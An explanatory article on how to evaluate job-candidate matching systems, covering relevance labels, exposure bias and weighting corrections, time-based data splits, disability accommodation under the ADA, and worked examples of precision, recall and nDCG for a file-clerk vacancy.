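# Evaluating job-candidate matching systems: ranking metrics, fairness and accommodation

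## What a matching system does and what there is to evaluate

A job-candidate matching system is software that scores and ranks vacancies for a job seeker, or candidates for a vacancy. Job boards, professional networks, public employment services and employers run such systems, with employers often using ones built into their application software. These systems predate the web. *Job Recommender Systems* (de Ruijt and Bhulai, 2021) describes an early French service that job seekers reached through Minitel, a terminal connected to the telephone line. Job seekers submitted a query or a resume, and the program compared its words with a fixed dictionary of industries and skills, then returned vacancies that might interest them. The service could handle 200 connections at once. LinkedIn now searches hundreds of millions of profiles.

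Evaluating such a system means finding out how good its matches are, and for whom. Developers usually start by computing scores on records of past searches and applications. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out that "matching" is a loose word for what these systems do. A platform may find jobs for a seeker, find candidates for a recruiter, estimate whether a person meets the stated requirements, predict whether either side will respond, or recommend an interview. These decisions have different users and consequences, and a single "match score" doesn't show which of them the software has made.

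### The two directions of matching

Matching software can show jobs to a seeker. *CalCareers Develops AI for Job Seekers* (2026), a local news report, says that California added such a tool to CalCareers, its website for state jobs, in October 2026. A seeker uploads a resume, and the tool lists openings that fit the skills and experience in it. De Ruijt and Bhulai observe that writing on personnel selection tends to overlook these tools, even though they determine who is in the applicant pool. An employer who receives no application from a suitable person cannot tell whether that person lacked interest or never saw the advertisement.

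The software can also work in the other direction, showing candidates to a recruiter. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a product in which the recruiter enters job titles, skills, company names and free text. The recruiter can instead supply a job opening or the profile of an ideal candidate, and the software builds the query from it. The software returns a ranked list of people, whom the recruiter can then message.

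A job match needs the consent of two parties, whereas a film recommendation succeeds if the viewer likes the film. Geyik and colleagues therefore wanted candidates who both fitted the recruiter's query and would answer a message with interest. Zhao and Wei distinguish *qualification*, the evidence that a person meets job-related criteria, from *preference*, the willingness of either side. A candidate may want a job they can't get, or an employer may want a candidate who will decline. The software can also send too many job seekers to the same vacancy, which gives the employer more applications to read and each applicant a smaller chance of getting the job, even while clicks go up.

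How much harm an error does depends on whether the system ranks jobs for seekers or candidates for recruiters. A seeker who gets a poor list of jobs can see that it is poor and search again, but a candidate ranked 300th on a recruiter's list will probably never learn that the list existed.

### From the pool to the hire

Most large systems work in stages, with a faster step first, because careful scoring is slow and the pool is large. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) reports that LinkedIn's ranking software for job search has to be able to score 3.15 million items per second. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's current system turns the query and every document into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and retrieves the documents closest to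 the query. A small language model then rescores the top 250 results, predicting how relevant each one is and how likely the user is to click, apply or take some other action. Finally, the system applies business rules. Someone then reads the list, contacts some of the candidates, and perhaps hires one.

In this invented example, a county records office needs a clerk to file and retrieve documents, partly on paper and partly in a database. The advertisement asks for two years of office experience and mentions answering the telephone. The recruiter's software searches 30,000 profiles, and 40 of these people could do the job well and would accept it, though in practice nobody knows this number. The search might go as follows.

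| Stage | People remaining | Suitable people among them | Suitable people lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 30,000 | 40 | – |
| Retrieval | 500 | 28 | 12 |
| Filters on stated requirements | 300 | 22 | 6 |
| First 20 places of the ranking | 20 | 6 | 16 |
| Interviews | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The office needs only one clerk, so these losses may not harm it. They matter to the candidates who drop out, especially if the same kind of person drops out every time.

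Some of the damage can happen before retrieval, when the software reads the advertisement and the resumes. Zhao and Wei trace an imaginary search for a senior engineer, and the failure they put first is that the software silently turns a preference or an ambiguity into a hard exclusion. Here the obvious example is the telephone. The advertisement mentions it once, and the software records it as a requirement, though no one in the office decided that it was one. A scanning error in a resume can also delete the line that shows two years of office work.

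Retrieval misses people mainly because of differences in vocabulary. One of the 40 has spent six years as an "archive assistant" and has never used the words "file clerk". De Ruijt and Bhulai note that job seekers and recruiters often use different terms for the same skill. *JobMatchAI* (2026), which presents a newer matching platform, lists skill synonyms and nonlinear careers among the things keyword filters handle badly. Search by meaning helps, but it can still miss a qualified person with a rare job title, and later stages can't bring that person back, however good the ranking is.

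Filters go wrong most easily when information is missing. If a resume doesn't mention permission to work in the country, the filter should record "unknown", because recording "no" rejects the candidate without evidence. A ranking trained on recruiters' clicks will favour candidates whose profiles recruiters like to open, and they may not be the best at filing. The recruiter then reads 20 names, so a tiny difference in score between places 20 and 21 determines which candidate gets read.

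A human reviewer can correct some of this, but only for the candidates the system shows. Zhao and Wei call a sign-off "decorative approval" when the reviewer lacks the authority or the information to change anything. They want the reviewer to see the candidate pool, the filters and the evidence as well as the final names.

Messages, tests, interviews and an offer come between review and hire, and a candidate whom the software ranked first can still be eliminated by an online test that does not work with a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud for blind users). Evaluators would most like to count hires, but hires are also the hardest outcome to get data on. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that data on offers and acceptances may reach the developer late or never. A candidate whom no one called has no outcome, which is different from having a bad outcome.

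A candidate can also miss the same vacancy. The archive assistant uploads a resume to a job site, which ranks the clerk's post 60th among the recommended jobs. The assistant stops reading at the 15th, and the records office has no trace of the missed match.

### Labels, lists and two kinds of test

To score any of these stages, an evaluator needs a *relevance label*, a recorded judgment of whether a candidate and a job are a good match. The label can be a yes or no, or a grade. A person may assign it after reading both documents, or the evaluator may infer it from behaviour, such as an application or a reply. Increasingly, a language model supplies it. LinkedIn has a written product policy for grading the relevance of each pair of query and job, and Borisyuk and colleagues describe a model that applies such a policy tens of millions of times a day, giving grades from 0 to 4. The label is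 still a judgment under somebody's policy, so if the policy treats using the telephone as part of a file clerk's job, every score computed from the labels will reflect that assumption.

*Top k* means the first k places of a ranked list, where k is usually the number that a person will look at. For the clerk's recruiter, k is 20. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) evaluates LinkedIn's recruiting product by the fraction of the top k candidates who received a message from the recruiter and replied positively. That label combines the recruiter's interest with the candidate's, but does not measure whether the candidate could do the work. Precision, recall and the other ranking scores are calculated from such labels and the candidates' positions in the list.

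In an *offline evaluation*, the evaluator runs the system on stored data and shows the output to nobody. This is inexpensive, puts no applicant at risk, and lets the evaluator test two versions of the software on exactly the same searches. Its weakness is that the stored data record people's reactions to what an earlier system showed them. If the earlier system never showed the archive assistant to a recruiter, the data contain no reaction to that person, and a new system that finds them may get no credit.

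In a *field experiment*, which software companies call an A/B test, the evaluator randomly assigns real users to different systems and compares what they then do. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike on average, so a difference in behaviour beyond what chance would produce points to the software. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) applies this method to the design of a job recommender. In a 2017 competition on XING, a professional network, teams that passed a test on historical data then had their recommendations sent to real members. A live trial like this gives stronger evidence than a historical test alone, but it supports a claim about cause only if the assignment was random or the evaluator has another good way of making the groups comparable.

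### Accommodation, accessibility and who is qualified

Labeling candidates as qualified or unqualified requires deciding what they must be able to do, such as whether the clerk in the advertisement must be able to use a telephone. For disabled applicants in the United States, the law sets the standard. The employment provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) are in GovInfo's *Title 42*, the official text of that part of the US Code. They define a qualified individual as someone who, "with or without reasonable accommodation, can perform the essential functions" of the job. The employer's judgment of which functions are essential carries some weight, and a job description written before the employer advertised the job counts as evidence.

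The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act, divides this into two steps in its technical assistance manual. The employer first checks prerequisites such as education, experience and licences, then asks whether the person can do the essential tasks, with or without an accommodation. In one of the manual's examples, a file clerk's job description mentions answering the telephone, but other employees usually do this, so a deaf applicant who can file and retrieve documents should not count as unqualified. The manual adds that answering the telephone may be essential in a very busy office with only three employees.

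This is a problem for matching software because two offices can publish identical advertisements, yet the correct label for the same deaf applicant may differ between them. The label depends on facts about each office that the advertisement doesn't include.

The EEOC also distinguishes a task from the way it is done. In a job that involves a computer, it treats the ability to enter and retrieve information as essential, but not typing by hand or reading the screen by eye, because adaptive equipment can do both. A *reasonable accommodation* is a change to the hiring process, the job or the workplace that lets a disabled person compete for or do the job. The ADA's examples include modified schedules, new or altered equipment, adjusted examinations, and readers or interpreters. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002) gives the example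 of a cashier with lupus who tires easily and asks for a stool.

To accommodate someone, an employer does not have to remove an essential task or lower a production standard that applies to everyone, and may refuse a change that would cause "undue hardship", meaning significant difficulty or expense given the employer's resources. Within those limits, a person who can do the essential tasks once the change is in place is *qualified with accommodation*. The statute's definition does not treat this as a lower grade of qualification, so a relevance label that marks such a person as a weaker match because of the accommodation is wrong under that definition.

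*Accessibility* means that disabled people can use the application process, its tests and the workplace as they stand. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in its *General comment no. 2 (2014), Article 9, Accessibility*, ties accessibility to groups and accommodation to individuals. Accessibility must be provided before anyone asks for it. According to a passage of the same comment that the Carter Center reproduces, the duty to accommodate begins when a person needs an accommodation in a particular situation.

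*Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026), written for the American Foundation for the Blind, includes two cases that show the difference between accessibility and accommodation. In the first, a blind candidate took an English test that warned sternly against having other applications open, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. This was a failure of accessibility, because a test that worked with screen readers would have required no special request. In the second, a candidate had to film a 270-degree view of their face before an interview, but could neither hold the phone nor turn their head to the right. A different identity check, offered on request, would have been an accommodation. An accessible process may still need accommodations, since one candidate may want extra time on a test that everyone can read.

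### Who uses an evaluation, and for what

A developer has to decide whether to release a new version and what to repair first. LinkedIn bases launch decisions, as well as training, on the graded relevance judgments. To choose repairs, the developer needs results for each stage, because a problem at one stage may not be fixable at another. In the clerk's search, better ranking would not help the 18 suitable people who were dropped before ranking began.

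An employer decides whether to buy the software, which requirements to use as filters, and how far down the list to read. The vendor's average score across all its customers is weak evidence for these decisions, because the employer's vacancies and applicants may not be typical. The employer also can't leave legal compliance to the vendor, because the ADA prohibits employers from taking part in a contractual arrangement that has the effect of discriminating against their disabled applicants. A separate provision restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out those applicants.

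Auditors have the narrower task of deciding whether a particular claim about the system holds. How much they can determine depends largely on their access. Zhao and Wei found that public descriptions of well-known systems often omit the size of the pool at each stage. An auditor who sees only final lists can say little about retrieval. A regulator must decide whether to open an investigation, order a change or issue guidance. Published regulator audits document failures and repairs that others can learn from, but they may omit the provider's name and model details, which makes them less helpful to an employer choosing between two products.

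The job seeker has the least information but must decide whether to rely on the recommended jobs or search more widely, and whether to ask for an accommodation before a test. According to the EEOC, an applicant may ask at any point in the application process, in ordinary words and without mentioning the ADA. To ask in time, the applicant has to know that there is a test, what form it takes, whether it has a time limit and whom to contact. Shock and Silverman urge employers to display the instructions for requests prominently, especially where hiring is automated and an applicant may not meet a person until late in the process.

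## Choosing what counts as a good match

A year after the clerk's search, an evaluator at the software company checks the stored records to see which candidates were good matches. The records show whose profiles the recruiter opened, who received a message, who replied, who was interviewed and who got the job. Using each of these events to define a good match would give a different set of candidates, and so would asking a recruiter or a language model to judge the documents.

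Events are cheap to collect but hard to interpret, because several things have to happen before a success appears in the records. Zhao and Wei write its probability as a product:

P(recorded success) = P(shown) × P(acted on, if shown) × P(success, if acted on)

Suppose the old software shows the archive assistant in 10% of searches for clerks, recruiters write to the assistant in half of those, and the assistant replies with interest 60% of the time. The records will then show a success in 3% of searches (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6). Someone with the title "file clerk" who appears in 80% of searches, with the same contact and reply rates, will have a success in 24%. The whole eightfold difference comes from exposure, which is how often the software showed each of them. The contact and reply rates mix preference with qualification, in proportions that depend on the label.

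| Label | What it records | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Someone opened a profile or an advertisement | Claims about attention |
| Application | A seeker saw a job and chose to apply | Claims about which jobs seekers want |
| Reply to a recruiter | A recruiter wrote and the candidate answered | Claims about starting conversations |
| Shortlisting | An employer moved an applicant forward | Predictions of that employer's screening |
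| Hire | An employer made an offer and the candidate accepted | Claims about matches that ended in a job |
| Expert judgment | A person compared both documents with a rubric | Claims about apparent qualification |
| Language-model judgment | A model applied a written policy | The same claims, if people have checked a sample |
| Matching job title | Two texts share a title | A check that title search works |

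### Labels from behaviour

Clicks are the most plentiful of these labels but the weakest evidence of a good match. A recruiter may open a profile because it was listed first, or because the person once worked for a famous company. In *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) at LinkedIn trained a model with applications as the positive label. They reasoned that people weigh their qualifications and career plans before applying, whereas a click may show only initial interest. Applications were 16 times rarer than skips or clicks, so they trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. An evaluator should not balance a test set this way, because it would make good matches look far more common than they are.

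An application records only the job seeker's side of a match, and a missing application is even harder to interpret. Zhao and Wei give four possible reasons for one: the person never saw the job, did not want it, expected a rejection, or was unsuitable. A deaf candidate may well expect a rejection if the advertisement for the clerk job mentions the telephone, so using applications to label good matches can leave out people who would need an accommodation.

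Counting a positive reply as a good match gives results within days and suits a tool whose task ends with an introduction. But a qualified person who declines because they are happy in their current job gets the same label as someone the recruiter should never have contacted.

Shortlisting is closer to the employer's view of who is qualified, because someone has usually read the application. It is a sound label for predicting what the same employer will do next, but a poor one for judging whether the employer screens well. If a records office has always rejected people without telephone experience, software that also rejects them will score highly against its past shortlists.

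Being hired is good evidence that a candidate suits a job, but not being hired is only weak evidence that they don't. Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems*, point out that a vacancy usually has room for only one person or a few, so candidates compete for it. In the clerk's search, three suitable people reached the interviews and the office needed one. If the evaluator labels everyone who wasn't hired a bad match, the test set will mislabel 39 of the 40 people who could do the job.

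### Labels from reading the documents

Experts can judge pairs of candidates and jobs that have never interacted, for which no behavioural label exists. CareerBuilder, an American job board, used expert judgment to evaluate a new candidate recommender. *Embedding-based Recommender System for Job to Candidate Matching on Scale* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a manual examination of about 3,000 candidates, roughly 20 for each of 150 jobs. The new system's quality score was about 19% better than the old system's, and its nDCG, which also rewards placing the best candidates highest, was about 18% better. On live traffic, with clicks as the label, nDCG improved by about 37%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either nDCG figure, although the two tests differed in more than the label.

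CareerBuilder's hand-made labels covered only candidates the software had recommended, so they could not be used to count the suitable people it had missed. Recruiters and quality staff had scored candidates during development, and the developers had adjusted the software to those scores, so a final test needs new jobs and, if possible, new judges. The published account gives no rating scale and no figure for agreement between raters. Zhao and Wei recommend a written rubric, several ratings of each pair, and a record of disagreements that is kept even after they are settled. They add that agreement with one recruiter does not establish "human-level" performance unless the evaluator also reports how much recruiters differ from one another.

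Language models have made this kind of label cheap to produce. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn develops its relevance policy, its collection of human-judged precedents and its grading model together, using each to correct the others. Borisyuk and colleagues report that the production model agrees with the human precedents at a linear kappa of 0.77. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree; the linear version counts a two-grade disagreement twice as much as a one-grade disagreement. A kappa of 0.77 is high agreement, but only with LinkedIn's own policy. Le and colleagues also used the labels to detect declines in quality that measures of user engagement had missed.

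Near-perfect agreement with recruiters can be weak evidence of a model's accuracy. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), a model's labels matched 924 of the 927 decisions recruiters had recorded. But the recruiters had commented only on selected candidates and features, and the comparison was not blind, so some may have seen the model's answer and accepted it. The paper therefore calls the result agreement rather than accuracy. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) found that recruiters who agreed more with a model's judgments also agreed more with the majority of their colleagues. This suggests that the model follows the consensus, which can be wrong about a whole group of candidates.

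Whether judges are independent matters as much as whether they agree. Zhao and Wei warn that when one family of models writes, filters and judges the examples, an apparent gain may reflect a shared style. A company's own match score has a similar problem, since used alone it can show only that a new model finds the candidates the existing software already scores highly. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching*, compared search models for the staffing company ManpowerGroup with its deployed match score, and added a separate language-model judge.

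A shared job title is the weakest label in common use. *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System* (Al Awad and Omar, 2026) had no human judgments or user records for its 31,262 LinkedIn job postings. It used one posting's title as the query and graded each result against that posting: 3 for the same title, 2 for the same job function or industry, 1 for the same seniority or employment type, and 0 otherwise. Grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant. The best version of the system reached a precision of 0.80 in the first ten results and an nDCG of 0.95.

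The scores are high, but the test was easy. A hospital's advertisements for a surgeon and a cleaner share an industry, so each would count as relevant to the other. The titles used to set the grades also served as the queries, and the software gave them double weight in the text it searched. One version also added a bonus to postings that shared strong metadata with the original. Unsurprisingly, the settings that relied most on exact words scored best. Al Awad and Omar acknowledge that their labels are a rule of thumb and call for human judgments. Until someone collects those, the scores show that the software retrieves postings with similar fields. That is worth checking before release, but it is little evidence of whether a seeker could do the jobs or would want them.

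### Requiring both sides to agree

A label is *two-sided* if it is positive only when the seeker wants the job and the employer wants the seeker. *Modeling Two-Way Selection Preference for Person-Job Fit* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses such a label, built from 106 days of records at a recruiting platform. A pair counted as a match if both sides agreed to an interview, and one-sided approaches were recorded separately. In technology jobs, there were 925,193 matches and about 3.7 million unsuccessful approaches by candidates, or roughly four for every match. In sales, employers made most of the unsuccessful approaches, about 2.1 million against 145,066 matches, or 14 for every match. Counting every approach as a good match would therefore overstate success in both fields, mainly because of candidates' approaches in technology and employers' approaches in sales.

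*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* (Hayashi, Goda and Saito, 2025) defines a match as m = s × r, where s is 1 if the company sends a message and r is 1 if the job seeker responds positively, so m is 1 only if both happen. This definition makes matches scarce. If companies write to 10% of the people they see and 30% of those respond positively, only 3% of the pairs are matches.

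It is better to store the candidate's and employer's responses separately and multiply them later. When employers turn down candidates, the developer may need to improve how the system reads job requirements. When candidates turn down employers, the problem may be pay or location. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* shows that, for French job seekers, ranking jobs by preference and ranking them by the chance of being hired give different lists. Neither response measures qualification, so a claim about qualification needs a third label from someone who has compared the candidate's evidence with the job's essential tasks.

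### Candidates whom nobody saw

Stored data mostly record things that happened, but calculating ranking scores also requires negatives, or bad matches. Evaluators usually treat every pair without a recorded success as a negative, or draw some of those pairs at random. Yang and colleagues drew 20 jobs and 20 candidates for each true match. CareerBuilder did something similar in training, but first removed pairs from the same occupational group, because many of those would have been unrecorded good matches. The remaining negatives are more likely to be truly bad matches, but they test a ranking less well, because it is easy to tell a file clerk from a surgeon.

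Zhao and Wei describe PJB, a benchmark with nearly 300 job descriptions and nearly 200,000 resumes, which makes almost 60 million possible pairs. Only a little over 2,000 of those pairs have positive judgments. The rest may be unsuitable, or nobody may have assessed them. New software that finds a suitable but unassessed candidate may lose points if that candidate pushes someone with a positive judgment out of the first 20 places.

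*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls this distortion exposure bias and describes a standard correction, *inverse-propensity weighting*. The evaluator drops the unseen pairs and gives each observed one a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being shown. Take 100 file clerks and 100 archive assistants, all looking for office work:

| | File clerks | Archive assistants |
|---|---|---|
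| People in the pool | 100 | 100 |
| People the old software showed | 80 | 20 |
| Positive replies | 8 | 5 |
| Success rate if unseen people count as negatives | 8% | 5% |
| Weight of each reply | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted replies | 10 | 25 |
| Corrected success rate | 10% | 25% |

Applying the weights changes which group looks better to recommend, from the clerks to the assistants. To estimate how a new system would perform, Hayashi and colleagues multiply each recorded match by the new system's probability of showing that person divided by the old system's. If the new system would show an assistant with probability 0.6 and the old system did so with probability 0.2, a recorded match with that assistant counts three times.

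The 25% estimate assumes that the 20 assistants who appeared were like the 80 who did not. If the old software picked out the 20 strongest, 25% is too high. The estimate also depends on only five replies, and with three it would have been 15%. Evaluators often cap large weights to make the result more stable, but this introduces a new bias. Here, a cap of 3 would lower the estimate from 25% to 15%.

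Weighting cannot correct for people who had no chance of appearing in the data. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) uses weighting because hiring managers' decisions exist only for applicants who passed screening, and it notes that the correction works only if there is some noise in the selection. If a filter always rejects people without telephone experience, the data will contain no such people to weight up. The only remedy is to collect new data, either by having experts judge a sample of the rejected applicants or by running a trial that shows some of them to recruiters.

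The probabilities are often unknown. Hayashi and colleagues had to estimate them for Wantedly Visit, a job platform with over 4 million registered users. Plain weighting then overstated the new system's value, apparently because the estimates for the old system were too low. They got smaller errors by weighting only the companies' messages, which are more common than matches, and using a model to predict the responses. These methods don't change what the label means, so if recruiters ignore a certain kind of candidate for a bad reason, weighting only gives a more accurate estimate of how often they would do so.

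### Splitting the data by date

Matching software uses past data to rank people for later vacancies, so a test should train it on earlier data and evaluate it on later data. A common alternative, the leave-one-out split, hides each user's last action and trains on everything else. If one person's last action dates from March and another's from November, the software can train on events that happened months after the March action it has to predict. *SplitLight* (2026) checked this split on Diginetica, an online-shopping dataset, and found such leakage in 89% of the test cases.

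*Time to Split* (2025) recommends using one cut-off date for everybody and excluding all later data from training. Yang and colleagues split their 106 days of data this way, using the first 84 for training, the next 11 for choosing settings and the last 11 for testing. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, considers a single cut-off the closest approach to real use, though the data before and after it may differ substantially. For instance, a hiring freeze in the test period would make any system look worse.

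Besides dating each event, the evaluator needs the documents from that time. After the records office hires its clerk, the clerk's profile will list the job, so software tested on today's profile will have the answer in its input. Liu and colleagues therefore used each text as it stood at the moment of the action. The options should also be limited to items available at the time, as in *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025), so that a vacancy that opened in June cannot be a wrong answer for a search in May. Slow outcomes need a waiting period. If hires take two months, a candidate from the last week of the data has no outcome yet, and the evaluator should record it as unknown.

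### Choosing and documenting a label

1. Write down the claim that the evaluation has to support, and choose the label closest to it. For "recruiters will get more replies", use replies. For "these people can do the job", use expert judgment against the essential tasks, counting people who are qualified with accommodation as qualified.
2. Define positive, negative and unknown. Reserve "negative" for pairs that someone saw and turned down, or judged unsuitable, and say which side decided.
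3. Save the list that each user saw, with the date, the order and, where the software involves chance, the probability of showing each person.
4. Ask at least two people to judge a sample without seeing the software's scores. Draw it from the top k of every system under comparison and from candidates whom none of them showed. Report how often the judges agreed.
5. Set one cut-off date, restore the documents and open vacancies to their state at the time of each search, and fix how long to wait for outcomes.
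6. Repeat the comparison with a second label. If a different system wins, publish both results.
7. Publish the definitions, the rubric, the dates, the source of the negatives and the share of unknown pairs next to the scores.

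## Computing and reading precision, recall and ranking scores

Once the labels are fixed, the scores are arithmetic. Suppose the records office advertises a second clerk's job and twelve people apply. The software ranks them, and the recruiter has time to read five applications. The recorded labels mark four of the twelve as relevant:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
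| Relevant? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

### Counting relevant people in the top k

Precision at k = relevant people in the top k ÷ k

Recall at k = relevant people in the top k ÷ all relevant people

Three of the first five applicants are relevant, so precision at 5 is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. Four applicants are relevant in all, so recall at 5 is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Precision measures how much of the recruiter's reading is worthwhile, but only recall accounts for the relevant applicant at rank 6, whose application the recruiter never reads.

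*F1* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.9 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67. F1 lies closer to the lower of the two scores, so a system can't earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. It gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit anyone. A recruiter with plenty of good applicants hardly minds missing one, but being missed matters to that applicant.

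For a single vacancy and a fixed k, these three scores always rank two systems in the same order, because each depends only on the number of relevant people in the top k. The order can differ between scores when the evaluator averages over vacancies with different numbers of relevant applicants. The scores also have ceilings. For example, with four relevant applicants, precision at 10 cannot exceed 0.40, even if all four are in the top 10.

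### Scores that depend on order

*Average precision* takes the precision at the rank of each relevant person and averages these values over all the relevant people:

Average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6) ÷ 4 = 0.85

This uses the whole list. If the evaluator stops at rank 5, the fourth relevant applicant contributes nothing and the score falls to 0.69.

The *reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant person, which here is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The *mean reciprocal rank* is the average of this value over many searches. It works well for a user who stops at the first good result, such as a manager who needs anyone qualified for tomorrow's shift, but poorly for most job seekers, who need several openings to apply for.

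Mean reciprocal rank can also make a weak system look strong. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested eleven search models on invented profiles and project descriptions modelled on those of Malt, a freelancing platform. The model with the lowest nDCG at 10, 0.46, still had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81.

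*nDCG*, or normalized discounted cumulative gain, gives credit for every relevant person but gives less of it further down the list. Each person has a *gain*, which for yes/no labels is 1 or 0. The evaluator divides each gain by a discount that grows with rank, and adds up the results:

DCG at k = sum, for ranks i = 1 to k, of gain at rank i ÷ log₂(i + 1)

For the clerk's job, the relevant applicants at ranks 1, 2 and 4 give a DCG at 5 of 1 + 0.631 + 0.431 = 2.062. The best possible order puts all four relevant applicants first, which gives a DCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.431 = 2.562. The nDCG at 5 is therefore 2.062 / 2.562 = 0.80.

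The last column below shows what happens if the applicants at ranks 1 and 5 change places.

| Measure | Recruiter's question | Job seeker's question | Original order | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | How much of my reading is worthwhile? | How many of these five jobs are worth opening? | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall at 5 | How many of the suitable applicants will I read? | How many of the suitable jobs will I see? | 0.75 | 0.75 |
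| F1 at 5 | Does the list avoid both wasted reading and missed people? | Does it avoid both poor jobs and missed jobs? | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average precision | If I read on until I have found everyone suitable, how much reading do I waste? | The same, for suitable jobs | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Reciprocal rank | How soon do I reach someone suitable? | How soon do I reach a suitable job? | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| nDCG at 5 | Are the best applicants first? | Are the best jobs first? | 0.80 | 0.57 |

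The swap matters little to a recruiter who reads all five applications with equal care, but a good deal to one who tires after two. The order-sensitive scores penalize it by different amounts because they discount the lower ranks differently. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, point out that when a search has one relevant item, first place scores twice as much as second place in average precision, but only 1.58 times as much in nDCG.

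The choice of ideal order can change nDCG without anyone noticing. Al Awad and Omar, whose job recommender reached an nDCG of 0.95, describe the ideal as the results sorted by relevance. If an evaluator sorts only the results the system returned, relevant items outside the list don't lower the score. The clerk's ranking would then score 0.97 instead of 0.80, and a list with one relevant person, in first place, would score 1 however many other relevant people it missed.

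The other convention concerns duplicates, which are common on job sites because agencies repost vacancies. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents an AI framework for research groups, follows a standard rule in search evaluation by counting only an item's first appearance in a list.

### How far down people read

The value of k should match the number of results that users read, and the product's own logs are usually the best evidence of that number. In *Understanding User Behavior in Job and Talent Search*, Spina, Maistro and colleagues (2017) analysed four months of logs from SEEK, an Australian job site, covering about 140 million searches by job seekers and 1.2 million by employers. Clicks were most common in the first few places and then declined steadily, without the usual steep drop between pages. Employers went further down the list than job seekers. Both groups were more likely to click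 the last result on a page than the one above it, so neither a sharp cut at k nor nDCG's smooth discount exactly describes how they read.

The logs date from 2016, but Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, also cite evidence that recruiters explore ranked lists further than general users do, and that corporate vacancies often attract more than 200 applications. A k of 10 borrowed from web search may therefore be too small for a recruiter's tool. Short lists may suit job seekers, because a person can take only one or a few jobs at a time, as Mashayekhi and colleagues note.

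Recall nearly always rises as the list gets longer. In *RankPO* (2025), which trains a model to match jobs and candidates, one version of the model had a recall of 0.64 at 5, 0.74 at 20 and 0.83 at 100. Its mean reciprocal rank rose only from 0.69 to 0.70, because the first relevant result was usually near the top already. A large k can still be right for checking what retrieval passes to the next stage, and evaluators of the French employment service's recommender report recall at 100.

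Comparing the two directions of matching requires the same care. In *ConFit v2*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested one system in both directions on a recruiting dataset. Recall at 100 was 0.86 for ranking resumes, and recall at 10 was 0.94 for ranking jobs. Because the cutoffs and the pools differed, these figures do not establish that the software serves job seekers better than employers. For a second dataset, one table lists 0.97 as recall at 10 and another lists it as recall at 100, so the cutoff is unclear.

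### Grades, thresholds and severe mismatches

Yes/no labels don't distinguish a barely acceptable applicant from an outstanding one. Suppose an expert grades the applicants for the clerk job from 0 to 3, and the four relevant ones receive 1, 2, 1 and 3 in order of rank. The outstanding applicant, graded 3, is at rank 6, which the recruiter will not reach.

The evaluator must convert the grades into gains to compute nDCG. A *linear* gain is the grade itself. An *exponential* gain is 2^grade − 1, so grades 1, 2 and 3 become gains of 1, 3 and 7.

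| Treatment of the grades | Precision at 5 | nDCG at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 or higher counts as relevant | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Grade 2 or higher counts as relevant | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Linear gain | – | 0.52 |
| Exponential gain | – | 0.34 |

The same list of people can thus score anything from 0.34 to 0.80. *MuninAI* uses the linear gain, while Jouanneau and colleagues give the exponential formula, as do Al Awad and Omar. The exponential gain suits an employer who wants one outstanding hire, but yes/no labels may be better for a warehouse that needs thirty adequate people.

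People disagree about whether some matches meet the threshold for relevance. In the Malt benchmark, a language model graded each pair of profile and project from −2, a severe mismatch, to 3, an optimal match, and grades of 1 or more counted as relevant. Three people also graded 80 of the pairs. When their grades were converted to relevant or not relevant, two graders agreed on 81% of the pairs on average. Changes in precision can therefore come partly from who did the grading.

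Jouanneau and colleagues set grades of −2 and −1 to zero when they compute nDCG, as is standard, so a severe mismatch lowers the score no more than a neutral result does. In the clerk example, the list scores 0.80 whether the applicant at rank 3 is a near miss with 18 months of office experience or a surgeon who applied by mistake. A recruiter who keeps seeing severe mismatches will stop trusting the software, so the evaluator should also report how many appear in the top k.

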